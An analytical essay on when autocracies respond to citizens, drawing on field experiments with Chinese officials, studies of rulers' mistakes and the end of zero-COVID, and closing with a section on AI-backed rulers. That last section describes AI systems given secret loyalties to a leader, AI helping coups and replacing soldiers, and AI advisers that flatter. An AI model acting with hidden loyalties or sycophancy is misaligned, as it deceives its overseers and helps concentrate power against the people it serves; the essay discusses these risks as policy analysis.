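Feng Jianmei's family received an apology and money only after a photograph of her spread online. Officials may have responded because of the outcry, or because the photograph made the harm impossible to deny. In most case histories, harm to citizens and trouble for the rulers occur together, but an experiment can partly separate them. Researchers send many officials the same request, add a threat to some copies, and compare the replies. Because the copies with the threat are chosen at random, any large difference in the replies is probably due to the threat.

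### A hint of collective action

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, posted a request for help to 2,103 Chinese county governments on the online forums where residents can ask officials questions. They posed as a man who, like his wife, could not find work. The couple were supporting his sick mother and a son at school, and their residential committee had told him they did not qualify for *dibao*, a cash benefit for poor households. He asked the county's leaders to help him get it.

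About a quarter of the counties received only this request. In another quarter, the man added that people around him had the same problem and that, if the officials could not help, "we'll try to figure out what we can do together". In the rest, he either warned that he would have to report the matter to higher officials or mentioned that he was a long-standing, loyal member of the Communist Party.

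The researchers checked the forums 10 and 20 working days later. They counted any reply that was not automatic, even a request for more details, and recorded whether the public could read it and whether it explained how to get the benefit.

| What the man added to the request | Any reply (% of posts) | Reply the public could read (%) | Reply explaining how to get the benefit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
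| Nothing | 32 | 21 | 18 |
| Hint of collective action | 42 | 32 | 25 |
| Threat to tell higher officials | 40 | 26 | 23 |
| Claim of party loyalty | 36 | 25 | 18 |

The increase in the reply rate from each threat is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller difference for party members could well be. Most people who commented on the design beforehand thought the hint of collective action was too mild to have a measurable effect. In the revolt argument, elites make concessions when unrest would harm them more than conceding. County officials seem to reason similarly about a few neighbours who might act together, though this is very far from a threat to the regime's survival.

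The hint of collective action tested more than the effect of pressure, because the man also revealed that other families were going without the benefit. That would have given even an official who cared only about need more reason to answer him. The threat to tell higher officials avoids this problem because it contained no new information about anyone's hardship, and it still raised the reply rate by 8 percentage points.

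Officials also made more of their replies public when the man hinted at collective action (76 per cent) than when he made no threat (66 per cent) or threatened to complain to their superiors (64 per cent). Chen and colleagues suggest that one public answer can reassure a whole group, whereas an official who fears a bad report would rather settle the matter quietly. They had not predicted this pattern, so it needs confirming.

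Selectorate theory does not necessarily predict special treatment for party members. China has tens of millions of them, and the leaders probably don't need the support of one who has to ask for welfare on a public forum. Claiming loyalty raised the reply rate in counties with active forums. On average, though, officials responded more to citizens who might cause trouble than to those who claimed loyalty.

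### Private and public complaints about pollution

Replying to a citizen takes an official a few minutes. Making a factory cut its pollution is harder, since the factory may be important to the local economy. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) tested whether citizens could get officials to do it. They studied 24,620 plants that produce more than three-quarters of China's industrial emissions. Monitors at these plants send hourly readings to the authorities, who also publish them. Regulators already had the data to detect violations, yet more than a third of the plants broke the emission limits at some point in 2019.

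The researchers assigned each plant at random to one of three groups. From May to December 2020, they checked every day for plants that had broken the limits. They did nothing about violations by one-seventh of the plants. For five-sevenths, volunteers from environmental groups complained privately, by sending the regulator a direct message, using the government's complaints website or hotline, or telephoning the plant. For the remaining seventh, volunteers complained publicly on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the local regulator. The private and public complaints had the same core content.

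Plants in the group that received no complaints broke the limits on 0.94 per cent of days. Private complaints reduced this by about 24 per cent, to about 0.71 per cent of days, and public ones by about 62 per cent, to about 0.36 per cent. These averages include plants that never broke the limits during the experiment and so never received a complaint. Public complaints also reduced the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in plants' emissions by 12.2 per cent and average chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, by 3.7 per cent. Private complaints had little measurable effect on either.

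Comparing private and public complaints helps separate the effect of pressure from that of information. Regulators could already see the violation in their own data. A private complaint also showed them that somebody minded. A public complaint did the same, but it also let other people see the violation and watch how the regulator responded. If regulators had failed to act only because they had overlooked the violation or did not know that anyone cared, private complaints should have worked about as well as public ones. Instead, publicity seems to account for roughly three-fifths of the effect of a public complaint.

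Private complaints still prevented about a quarter of violations, more than one would expect if officials acted only under public pressure. Some regulators may have thought that a citizen with a valid complaint deserved action. Others may have been following procedure, since the two environmental bureaus that the researchers visited required staff to deal with nearly all complaints. Private complaints also put some pressure on officials, because a person who gets no answer can complain publicly later. Some of the private complaints went only to the plant, and these had about the same effect as those to regulators. Regulators' conscience therefore probably explains only part of the reduction.

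A further test varied only how popular a public complaint appeared to be. The researchers paid a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts, which otherwise received fewer than one on average. Regulators replied to 15.5 per cent of the posts without added likes and shares. The additions raised the reply rate by about 6 percentage points, doubled the average length of replies, and made regulators nearly 65 per cent more likely to document an inspection. The pollution was no worse in these cases, so a regulator concerned only with the harm would have had no reason to treat them differently.

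Regulators might respond to likes because they want to do what the public wants, or because they fear protests. Buntaine and colleagues favour the second explanation. Regulators told them that political leaders wanted growth, which usually meant going easy on important local firms, but that a protest could end a career. Environmental bureau heads who were further into their five-year terms, and so closer to a possible promotion, responded more strongly to public complaints. The researchers could not assign officials to career stages at random, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on likes.

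The volunteers threatened to go to higher officials in half of their direct messages to regulators, but this had no clear effect on replies or inspections. This seems to conflict with the result for welfare requests. Perhaps the threat meant less to environmental regulators because their superiors could already see the plants' emissions, while county officials' superiors would not otherwise have heard about one family's benefits.

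Regulators might have met the complaints by moving inspectors away from other plants, which would have helped some neighbourhoods at the expense of others. To check, the researchers put 95 per cent of plants in the complaint groups in some cities and 70 per cent in others. Plants that received no complaints did not pollute more in the cities with more complaints. The air in those cities also contained about 3.5 per cent less sulphur dioxide, though this estimate is imprecise. Most of the large plants the researchers visited already had the equipment to meet the limits and sometimes switched it off to save energy, so complying was fairly cheap. Regulators might resist more if enforcing the limits meant closing a plant.

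### Publishing how much cities disclose

Publicity can also change how officials behave even when the public pays little attention to it. VoxDev's *Increasing government transparency reduced pollution violations and improved air quality in China* (2025) describes an experiment with 50 Chinese cities. Researchers and a Chinese environmental organisation rated how well each city followed national rules on disclosing information about pollution, but did not rate the pollution itself. They published the ratings of 25 randomly chosen cities and kept the other 25 secret.

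The cities with published ratings began to disclose more. Over the next five years their firms broke emission limits on about 37 per cent fewer days than firms in the other cities, and air pollution was 8 to 10 per cent lower. The improvement came mainly from firms that had often broken the limits before. City governments also carried out 90 per cent more inspections.

Residents do not seem to have forced the change. Online searches for "haze" and "environmental pollution" did not increase, and earlier research had found no more attention from citizens or the news media in the rated cities. City leaders may have worried about how their superiors would react to a poor rating, since the central government set the disclosure rules. They may also have wanted to do better once someone had measured their performance. The first motive fits the claim about costs and the second does not, but the experiment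 cannot distinguish them. In either case, the cleaner air also benefited people who could not protest.

### Requests from people with Muslim names

If the claim is right, officials will neglect people who cannot hurt them. Distelhorst and Hou (2014), in *Ingroup Bias in Official Behavior*, tested how Chinese officials treat a minority by varying only the name on a request. Posing as an unemployed person, they asked city governments how to qualify for *dibao* through the "Mayor's Mailbox", an online service for questions and complaints. Officials were 33 per cent less likely to help when the name was Muslim than when it suggested no particular ethnic group. The Economist's *China’s minorities have a tough time finding jobs* describes the Muslim names as Uighur.

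Distelhorst and Hou's evidence on this neglect fits a simple explanation, that officials favour people from their own group. They found little sign that officials ignored Muslims because China's Muslims are weak or because officials expected nobody to punish them for it. Private citizens also favour their own group. Hou, Liu and Crabtree (2020), in *Anti-muslim bias in the Chinese labor market*, sent more than 4,000 invented applications to employers in China and found that Muslim applicants were over 50 per cent less likely to get a callback.

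This result is some evidence against the claim about costs, because it suggests that officials' feelings about people affect whom they help, apart from any gain or loss to themselves. But the powerless, who most need officials' sympathy because they have no other way to make officials act, may get the least of it.

### Similar audits in democracies

Officials in democracies also answer some people less often than others. Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, emailed simple questions to more than 19,000 American public bodies. Senders with white-sounding names got answers to about 72 per cent of their emails. Senders with black-sounding names were almost 4 percentage points less likely to get an answer, and the answers they got were less likely to be friendly. The relative gap was about 5 per cent, much smaller than the gap in China,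 though the comparison is rough because the questions and the officials differed.

The right to vote has evidently not been enough to secure equal treatment from officials. Black Americans can vote, and so can the groups that South African councillors neglected in a similar study. Newland and Liu (2021), in *Ethnic identity and local government responsiveness in Taiwan*, cite that study and a review by the political scientist Mia Costa, who found across dozens of such experiments that members of minorities were almost 10 percentage points less likely to get a reply.

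Officials in Taiwan came closer to equal treatment. Newland and Liu asked district chiefs about childcare benefits, using either an ethnic Chinese name or one from Taiwan's indigenous peoples, who make up about 2 per cent of the population. In the first round, the chiefs replied to 84 per cent of inquiries with Chinese names and 79 per cent of those with indigenous names. The difference could have been due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a gap of up to 13 points.

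Newland and Liu attribute this result to how Taiwan's bureaucracy works. Many local governments set deadlines for replies, several officials handle each request, and superiors check how districts perform. Each district must also have a desk for indigenous people. Elections may explain less of the result, since districts with elected chiefs gave shorter and less helpful answers than those with appointed chiefs. Officially indigenous districts, all of which elect their chiefs, replied to only 58 per cent of requests in the first round, compared with 84 per cent elsewhere. Indigenous people might therefore get worse service because of where they live, even if no official treats them differently because of their names.

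Rules of this kind could protect people in an autocracy too, but only if someone wants and enforces them. In Taiwan, protest movements and competitive elections helped indigenous people win their own ministry and reserved seats in parliament. An autocrat could create such institutions by decree, but could abolish them just as easily.

Köhler, Matsusaka and Wu (2023) made the closest comparison between regimes in *Street-level responsiveness of city governments in China, Germany, and the United States*. They asked more than 6,000 cities the same question, how to open a factory. Chinese cities answered 36 per cent of the requests, German cities 37 per cent and American cities 22 per cent. Chinese officials were less likely to answer women than men but treated foreigners and citizens alike, whereas German and American officials were less likely to answer foreigners.

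Köhler and colleagues point to ordinary prejudice as the explanation for this, since it matched the attitudes that people in each country had expressed in surveys. Foreigners cannot vote in most German or American elections, but the researchers conclude that a wish to please voters was probably not the reason, because reply rates were no higher where more people voted.

Chinese officials seem to have paid more attention to what their superiors wanted. They were more likely to answer someone planning to make construction materials than someone planning to recycle waste, as one would expect if superiors reward growth. German and American officials made no significant distinction between the two. Chinese cities also replied slightly more often just before the political meetings that decide mayors' next posts. The increase was among the recycling requests, perhaps because national leaders were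 then stressing environmental protection.

### Replies to people who made no threat

In the welfare experiment, about a third of counties answered a man who had made no threat. *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule* (Distelhorst and Hou, 2017) reports a higher rate, with city governments giving helpful answers to 43 per cent of 1,225 requests about matters such as poverty relief, the minimum wage and business taxes. In comparable studies, American state legislators answered 57 per cent of questions about registering to vote, and South African councillors answered 22 per cent of questions about infrastructure.

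If officials respond only to threats, they should have ignored these people. A defender of the claim about costs can reply that officials lose something by ignoring even a polite request. Chen and colleagues report that superiors evaluate offices on how quickly and thoroughly they handle online requests. An official might therefore answer a harmless person to get a good evaluation.

The superiors may have selfish reasons too. Distelhorst and Hou argue that autocrats need citizens' complaints to learn which policies are failing, and that citizens will stop writing if nobody answers. On this account, a government answers even harmless people to keep information coming in, which would ease the dictator's dilemma, in which subordinates hide bad news from the ruler. City governments gave more helpful answers in places with more strikes and a larger share of industry and services. This is consistent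 with the argument, but such places differ from others in many ways.

Neither explanation excludes kindness. Someone who reads about a sick mother and an unemployed couple may want to help, and answering takes only a few minutes. But the experiments suggest that this kindness is limited. When the man made no threat, more than two-thirds of counties did not answer his request, and adding one sentence about the officials' superiors changed the behaviour of about one county in twelve.

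### From answering requests to ending wrongs

These experiments tested local officials, not China's rulers. A county official who responds to a threat may fear losing a promotion, which does not endanger the regime. But national leaders decide what ends a local official's career, and they have chosen to punish officials severely for unrest. Local officials' fear of small protests may therefore partly reflect the leaders' fear of larger ones. If so, the leaders' concern for survival affects many decisions about matters that do not themselves threaten the regime. The experiments cannot show whether the leaders would give up one of their own policies for the same reasons.

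Officials can also answer a request without correcting the problem behind it. Chen and colleagues asked officials only for information and did not find out whether anyone would have received the benefit. In the pollution experiment, plants did cut their emissions, but the volunteers were asking regulators to enforce limits that the central government had already set. Officials might respond very differently to a complaint that a law is itself unjust, since acting on it would mean defying their superiors.

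Animals, infants and future people cannot post on a forum, but others can post for them. The volunteers who complained about pollution did not have to live near the plants or show that the smoke had harmed them. Their complaints presumably led to cleaner air for infants and wild birds near those plants, and may also benefit people not yet born.

These beings gained from the complaints partly because their interests coincided with those of people who could protest. Everyone near a plant breathes the same air, so a regulator had reason to fear that a popular post might lead the neighbours to protest. A post about the treatment of hens in a closed shed might not raise that fear. None of these experiments tested complaints about cruelty to animals, and China has no general law against it that the volunteers could have cited. Researchers could run a similar test with public and private complaints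 about breaches of the rules China does have for wildlife and laboratory animals.

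## Dangerous errors that autocracies corrected late or not at all

Autocrats often fail to correct errors that endanger the whole regime, even though a mild hint of collective action made Chinese county officials more responsive. Tsar Nicholas II took Russia into the First World War and lost his throne and his life. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 and kept his army there until an international coalition drove it out. These cases are consistent with the claim that autocracies correct only errors that hurt their rulers. But they matter to anyone who hopes to protect people by making their mistreatment harmful to the rulers, because that approach depends on how reliably rulers correct the errors that hurt them.

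### Regimes that fell through their rulers' mistakes

In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined how autocracies became more democratic between 1800 and 2015. Researchers define democratisation in different ways, so he applied eight definitions and found 316 episodes in total. He dropped 46 that did not match any identifiable reform. He summarised each of the other 270 using histories, memoirs, diaries and newspapers, and judged on a five-point scale whether a mistake by the rulers had contributed to the outcome.

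A mistake in this sense is a choice that gave the ruler worse prospects than another option open to him at the time. This includes choices that were well reasoned but based on false information, though not sensible gambles that failed. Treisman distinguished ten kinds of mistake, such as starting a war and doing badly in it, calling an election and losing it, and shooting protesters when this brings more people onto the streets.

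Mistakes "probably" or "very probably" contributed to 74 per cent of the episodes on average, and to between 67 and 85 per cent depending on which of the eight definitions is used. Rulers chose reform without any clear mistake in 23 per cent, and in the remaining 3 per cent they lost power although they had made none. General Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina was one of the rulers who made a mistake. He invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 because he thought Britain would not fight, but Argentina surrendered within three months and he had to resign. Other rulers also made mistakes abroad. The Greek colonels provoked Turkey over Cyprus in 1974, and Idi Amin of Uganda invaded Tanzania in 1978.

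These results also count against the argument that frightened elites grant the vote to make their concessions credible. Popular unrest preceded at least three-quarters of the episodes, but only about 5 per cent fit the rest of that argument. Rulers often misjudged the unrest. In about 22 per cent of episodes they used violence that strengthened the opposition, and in about 13 per cent they refused concessions that might have calmed it. In 1848 the politician Adolphe Thiers begged King Louis-Philippe of France to give the vote to another 50,000 or 100,000 people. The king replied that he could not part with his majority, and he soon lost the throne.

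Anyone who knows that a regime fell can find a decision to blame for it. Treisman tried to guard against this by leaving out about 7 per cent of possible mistakes, because avoiding them would have required a very different history. In about two-thirds of the cases with a mistake, the ruler had made at least two, so rejecting one would not change the classification. A research assistant independently coded 14 episodes and agreed about all 12 that Treisman had attributed to mistakes. But the assistant used the same sources and knew how each episode ended. Warnings from the time, like the one Thiers gave, are stronger evidence that a ruler could have known better.

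Treisman acknowledges that he studied only episodes that ended in democratisation, which is a more serious limit. Mao made a colossal error in the Great Leap Forward but ruled until his death, so he does not appear in the data. The 74 per cent figure is the share of democratisations that involved mistakes, not the likelihood that a mistake will bring a regime down.

A mistake about how to keep power may also correct a wrong. Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship and repression in the Soviet Union to strengthen Communist rule, but he undermined it. Concessions that strengthened the opposition contributed to about a tenth of Treisman's episodes. Gorbachev's fall, like the unrest after Russia freed its serfs, gives other autocrats a reason to leave abuses alone.

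### Why a ruler may choose worse advisers

The ruler in the dictator's dilemma wants to hear the truth, but Egorov and Sonin (2026) explain in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* how a rational ruler might deliberately choose advisers who know less.

In their model, the ruler is sometimes vulnerable to a challenger. He can protect himself with an expensive precaution, but he cannot tell when he needs it, so he appoints an adviser to warn him. The adviser's competence is the probability that he reads the situation correctly. The opposition may offer the adviser a reward for keeping quiet about a danger, which he collects if the ruler falls. If the ruler survives, he punishes the adviser for lying.

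This makes a competent adviser more dangerous than a mediocre one. A competent adviser who sees that the ruler is vulnerable can be nearly certain that a lie will succeed, and will therefore betray him for a modest reward. A mediocre adviser who sees the same signs may have misread them, and risks punishment for nothing. If q is the probability that the ruler is vulnerable, θ the adviser's competence, w the wage for loyalty and π the punishment, the adviser lies only for a reward larger than

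w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − θ) / qθ.

Suppose that q is one-half, w is 1 and π is 4. An adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time will lie for any reward above about 1.6, while one who is right 60 per cent of the time needs more than 4.3. Suppose also that the opposition offers enough to make the competent adviser suppress three-fifths of the warnings he should give, and the mediocre adviser one-fifth.

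| | Competent adviser (90% accurate) | Mediocre adviser (60% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers missed honestly, per 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Dangers concealed, per 100 | 54 | 12 |
| Total dangers without a warning, per 100 | 64 | 52 |
| False alarms, per 100 safe periods | 4 | 32 |

The mediocre adviser makes many more honest errors, but the ruler is less likely to be caught unprepared. A ruler who would lose only his office might still prefer the competent adviser, to avoid so many false alarms, but one who expects to be killed if he falls will care more about the 12 extra dangers.

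A ruler who kills his rivals is less likely to face a challenge next year, but he has more to lose if he is overthrown. His successor would have good reason to kill him, since he might otherwise return and kill again. Because the stakes are higher, he chooses less competent advisers. He also has no reputation for mercy left to protect, so he keeps killing rivals. Egorov and Sonin call such a regime a degenerate autocracy.

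Egorov and Sonin's equations cover only warnings about a challenger, but they argue informally that advisers chosen for loyalty will also give poor advice about wars and economic campaigns. They describe how Vladimir Putin came to rely on old personal connections, gave high office to as many as seven former bodyguards, and ignored experts who doubted that Russia should invade Ukraine. Almost a million Russians left the country in the first two years of the war. The invasion did the regime a lot of damage, but four years later Putin had not reversed it.

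Hindsight is a problem here too. Egorov and Sonin concede that someone could have made a case beforehand for every disastrous decision they list, and that Galtieri had some reason to expect a weak British response. Their model also does not make decline inevitable, because rulers who expect to survive a loss of power may spare their rivals and appoint competent people. General Francisco Franco brought capable economic reformers into Spain's government in the late 1950s, nearly two decades after he won control of the country. By then he had greatly reduced repression, as the model would predict.

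Many dictators also come to understand foreign governments better with experience, and they take steps to improve debate among their advisers when this is not too risky politically. Soviet leaders knew that the KGB, their intelligence service, was biased about the United States, and relied more on their own impressions from meetings with Americans. Saudi Arabia hired former advisers to Donald Trump to help it prepare for his visit in 2017.

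These examples are compatible with the model, because an expert on American politics cannot overthrow the Saudi king, whereas a security chief who knows which generals are disloyal might be able to. We should therefore expect autocrats to get good advice about matters that do not affect their own position, and worse advice about errors for which they are personally responsible.

### The rising cost of zero-COVID

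Xi Jinping took much of the credit for China's zero-COVID policy. From January 2020 the government tried to stop every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. This kept the virus largely out of China for two years, while it killed millions of people elsewhere. *Inferring China’s excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic using online mourning* uses internet searches for funeral terms to estimate deaths, and puts the number of lives saved by November 2022 at about 1.48 million.

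Zero-COVID became an error when the Omicron variant arrived, because Omicron spread too easily for lockdowns to contain it for long. *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (Pei, 2023) traces the growing cost to the state. The economy grew by 4.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2022 and hardly at all in the second. Manufacturing shrank for four months in a row from August. Health spending rose by nearly 18 per cent over the year, and Pei attributes about $33 billion of the increase to zero-COVID. Local governments paid most of this while their income from land sales was collapsing, partly because of a property slump.

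*The A4 Movement* (Thornton 2023) describes a night-time bus crash that killed 27 people whom Guizhou officials were sending to quarantine. A three-year-old boy in Lanzhou died of carbon monoxide poisoning after his family could not get emergency care in a locked-down area. Millions of people read about such cases online while confined to their homes.

The leaders heard proposals for a less drastic approach. In March 2022 officials in Shanghai tried testing and restricting one neighbourhood at a time. Infections kept rising, and under pressure from Beijing the officials locked down the whole city for about two months. Thornton reports that by May the authorities had disciplined more than 4,000 local officials over 51 outbreaks. That month Xi told the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making body, to fight anyone who questioned the policy. In July the Politburo said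 that officials should measure the policy's costs in political terms.

Pei concludes that the leaders kept zero-COVID for most of 2022 mainly because they did not want to lose control of the virus before the October party congress, which gave Xi a third term. If so, they delayed correcting an error that was damaging the state out of concern for power. They had also been slow to end the birth limits, but much of the harm from those lay decades ahead, while zero-COVID was draining local budgets every month.

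### What the protests changed

On 11 November, three weeks after the congress, the government announced twenty measures that relaxed the policy slightly. Local officials did not know whether to believe them. Infections were rising fast, and an official who eased restrictions could still be punished for an outbreak, so several cities locked down again.

On 24 November a fire killed at least ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. The area had been under lockdown for more than a hundred days. Thornton writes that someone had welded the exits shut from outside. Local officials denied this and blamed the residents' poor ability to rescue themselves. Over the next few days people protested in at least 39 cities and on more than 200 campuses. Many held up blank sheets of paper, and a few called for Xi to resign.

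Pei thinks Xi decided on 27 November to end zero-COVID, at an emergency meeting that the party never announced. The evidence is indirect but fairly persuasive. That morning the party's newspaper carried an authoritative commentary promising to maintain zero-COVID. The next day's commentary by the same pseudonymous writer did not mention it. On 30 November, according to Frontline, the vice-premier Sun Chunlan left the term out of a speech and referred to the virus's "decreasing pathogenicity". The government lifted most restrictions on 7 December.

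Doctors had known for most of the year that Omicron was relatively mild, so its mildness cannot explain why the government acted that week. Both Pei and Thornton think the protests affected the timing but were not the main cause. Pei adds that the crowds were probably not very large and that the police could have crushed them quickly. The economic damage and the spread of Omicron had already persuaded the leaders to begin a gradual relaxation, and the protests made it sudden.

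Asialink's *China after zero-COVID* suggests instead that the protests gave the government an excuse to reopen that it may have been looking for. This is possible, but a government hoping to reopen would presumably have stocked up on medicine first. *The Collapse of Zero-COVID* emphasizes local officials, who took the December announcement as a signal to reopen at once and feared being left behind. On this account, Beijing merely accepted what they had done when it issued a circular on 26 December. That helps explain why the last restrictions disappeared so quickly, but not why Beijing changed its message in late November.

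The reversal therefore fits the claim that autocracies correct errors that harm their rulers, but gives less support to the narrower claim that they correct only errors that threaten the regime's survival. It also shows that correction can come months after the harm, since the damage was large by the spring and the government made no serious change until the autumn.

### Deaths after reopening

About 80 to 90 per cent of China's people caught COVID within roughly two months. The government reported about 81,000 deaths in hospital by the end of January 2023. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on excess deaths, those above the number expected in normal times. Four studies estimated between 0.71 million and 1.87 million excess deaths in the country or its cities.

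*Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the highest estimate, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 4.4 million deaths. It used university obituaries and internet searches, and found that most of the dead were old. Official death records from one district of Shanghai are more reliable but cover few people. They show 20,990 deaths in eleven weeks, compared with about 7,650 expected.

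*Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China during the COVID-19* (Li, 2025) used national statistical yearbooks and found fewer deaths during the pandemic years than the age and sex of the population would predict. But annual totals can hide a short surge, and Li acknowledges that the official data may not be entirely accurate. Given the Shanghai records and the reports of overwhelmed crematoriums, a death toll of several hundred thousand or more seems much more likely than the official figure.

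The leaders had reason to expect this, because in May 2022 researchers had published a forecast of 1.55 million deaths if the virus spread freely, and had advised how to reopen more safely. Vaccinating the oldest people was an obvious precaution, but in November 2022 only about two-thirds of people over 80 were fully vaccinated and only about 40 per cent had received a booster. China had begun its vaccination campaign with adults of working age. The government also refused to approve the more effective foreign mRNA vaccines for its own citizens, though it allowed them for foreign residents.

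On 29 November the health authorities announced a campaign to vaccinate more old people. The government lifted most restrictions eight days later, before the campaign could achieve much. Students, factory workers and middle-class residents had shown they could make trouble, and they got relief almost at once. Frail people in their eighties needed a few more months of protection and had no comparable way to demand it. This is what we would expect if the people who could make trouble determined how the government reversed its policy.

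Indifference to the old does not fully explain these deaths. Zero-COVID had protected old people for almost three years at great expense, though it also brought the leaders prestige. Many old people and their families were afraid of the vaccine. Pei emphasises that local officials feared seeming disloyal if they added hospital beds or pressed old people to get vaccinated while Xi was promising to keep the virus out. The leaders may have wanted to avoid these deaths and still have created a system in which nobody dared to prepare for them.

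China's leaders made no amends afterwards. In February 2023 the Standing Committee described the reopening as a miracle in human history. The South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid* cites a source who said that Xi, in a private meeting with a European leader, had acknowledged students' frustration. That gave some recognition to the protesters but none to the people who had died.

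### Wrongs that ended with the regime

An error that rulers do not correct may destroy them, and their fall may end some of their other wrongs. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975, killed or starved well over a million people. They also attacked villages across the border in Vietnam. Vietnam invaded at the end of 1978 and drove them from power within weeks, which ended the mass killing.

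An error that brings down a regime can first greatly increase the harm the regime does. Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 helped make the war unwinnable for Germany, but it also brought millions more Jews under German control, and the Nazis went on murdering them until the Allied armies arrived. Victims who depend on their rulers' defeat may wait a long time, and longer still if AI makes regimes harder to overthrow.

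Correction also depends heavily on who takes over. Argentina's junta had committed most of its murders before the Falklands War, so its fall mattered more for repair than for stopping the killing. The elected government that followed put the junta's leaders on trial in 1985. In Uganda, by contrast, tens of thousands of civilians died in a civil war under Milton Obote after Amin fell. New rulers have an obvious reason to expose crimes that discredit the people they replaced, but much less reason to end a practice that both sides accept, such as Argentina's treatment of its cattle, which the trials did not change.

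## Whether AI-backed rulers would correct wrongs to voiceless beings

Argentina's generals fell from power after losing a war, and China's villages returned to household farming only after Mao died. Rulers who could rely on advanced AI might avoid losing wars, live much longer and run an economy without willing workers. AI might also help them learn more about the harm they do and make them rich enough to end it with almost no sacrifice. The effect on beings that can never protest would depend on which pressures AI removes and on what rulers want once they are safe.

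Most of the arguments are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, and superintelligence, which would do it far better. No ruler has yet depended on either to stay in power, so the evidence here is much weaker than for Russian serfdom or China's farms.

### Workers, soldiers and supporters

Even a brutal autocrat needs people to work, fight and carry out orders, and they can hurt him by doing these things badly. Chinese villagers deprived the state of grain by working half-heartedly for the collective. The government dropped the one-child limit largely because it expected to run short of workers. If machines grew the food and ran the factories, idle villagers would not reduce the harvest, and a shrinking population might save the state money.

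AI could also replace soldiers and officials. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with machines built to obey one man would remove that check on him. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, summarises an analysis of this risk by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A leader might make AI systems loyal to himself instead of to the state, or someone might give them secret loyalties that nobody else could detect. A small group might also gain sole access to AI that was exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or developing weapons.

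In selectorate theory, a ruler who needs fewer supporters has less reason to provide public goods. A ruler with robot police and soldiers might need only the engineers who maintain them, and perhaps eventually not even those. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, argues that existing AI has already begun to reduce the number of supporters needed. Its example is Claude Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public. The post claims only that fewer people could now cause targeted disruption, but governing a country afterward still takes many people.

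China's police already use facial recognition, and its internet companies use software to find and delete posts about protests. Yet the protests of November 2022 still spread across the country and hastened the end of the zero-COVID policy. Surveillance had evidently not yet made unrest harmless to the rulers, but AI has improved a great deal since.

Animals and infants never had any labour to withhold, so they would lose nothing directly, but they would lose the protection they get from people whose interests happen to match theirs. The experiment on pollution complaints probably gave wild birds cleaner air because regulators feared the neighbours. If officials no longer had to fear the neighbours, the birds would lose that protection too.

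MacAskill suggests several ways to keep rulers dependent on other people. Governments could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. They could also buy military AI from several suppliers so that no single company or faction controls it. For countries that are already autocracies, he proposes communication tools that are hard to censor. Democracies could adopt the first two measures now, but an autocrat would have strong reasons to reject them.

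### Better information and fewer mistakes

AI could ease the dictator's dilemma. Software analyzing satellite images of China's fields in 1959 could have shown Beijing how small the harvest was, without an official's career incentive to misreport it. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a competent adviser is dangerous because the ruler's enemies can pay him to keep quiet. An AI adviser that nobody could bribe would give the ruler both competence and loyalty. But the ruler would have to trust the people who built it, and they might have made it secretly loyal to someone else.

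AI advisers can also flatter. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, warns that AI systems may persuade people that their own bad ideas are good, and cites reports of such sycophancy. A ruler who rewarded agreeable answers might get an AI that flattered him as his courtiers did.

Accurate information would help most with errors that hurt the ruler, since he already wants to correct those. He might learn how much pain his country's farms cause animals and do nothing about it. He would also make fewer of the mistakes that bring regimes down. Mistakes contributed to most of the democratisations that Treisman studied. An adviser who had convinced Galtieri that Britain would fight for the Falklands would have saved hundreds of lives, but might have kept the junta in power.

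### Death, rivals and lock-in

Many corrections have come only after a ruler died. Alexander II, for example, freed serfs whom his father had left in bondage. Advanced AI might end this source of change by making a regime's values permanent, an outcome known as lock-in. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a lock-in event as one that greatly reduces the uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run.

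Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, uses this definition because it covers rulers who could change course but never will. MacAskill summarises Finnveden and colleagues' view of how a dominant power could preserve a constitution indefinitely. The power would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and make every military and police machine obey that AGI. It would store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the working copies learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. Such a system could harm hens for ever if the ruler protected farmers' property and never thought about the hens.

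The ruler might also survive in person. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Medicine developed with AI might stop people from ageing. Even a mortal ruler could choose the values of the next generation, because most new beings would probably be AI systems that somebody had designed. The regime would need no secret police to watch citizens designed to approve of it, and those citizens would not campaign for animals unless their designer wanted them to.

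Lock-in makes a ruler's values matter more, whatever they are, so kind policies could last longer too. The shogun Tsunayoshi's dog pounds were closed by his successor, Ienobu, in the year Tsunayoshi died. If Tsunayoshi had never died, he could have kept them open, but he could also have kept executing people who harmed dogs.

Foreign pressure helped end slavery in Saudi Arabia, and foreign armies ended the killing in Cambodia and Nazi Germany. A world government or a single dominant country would face no such pressure. Rival countries might also become unable to threaten one another if technology made defence much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space, where whoever first settled a star system might be able to hold it indefinitely.

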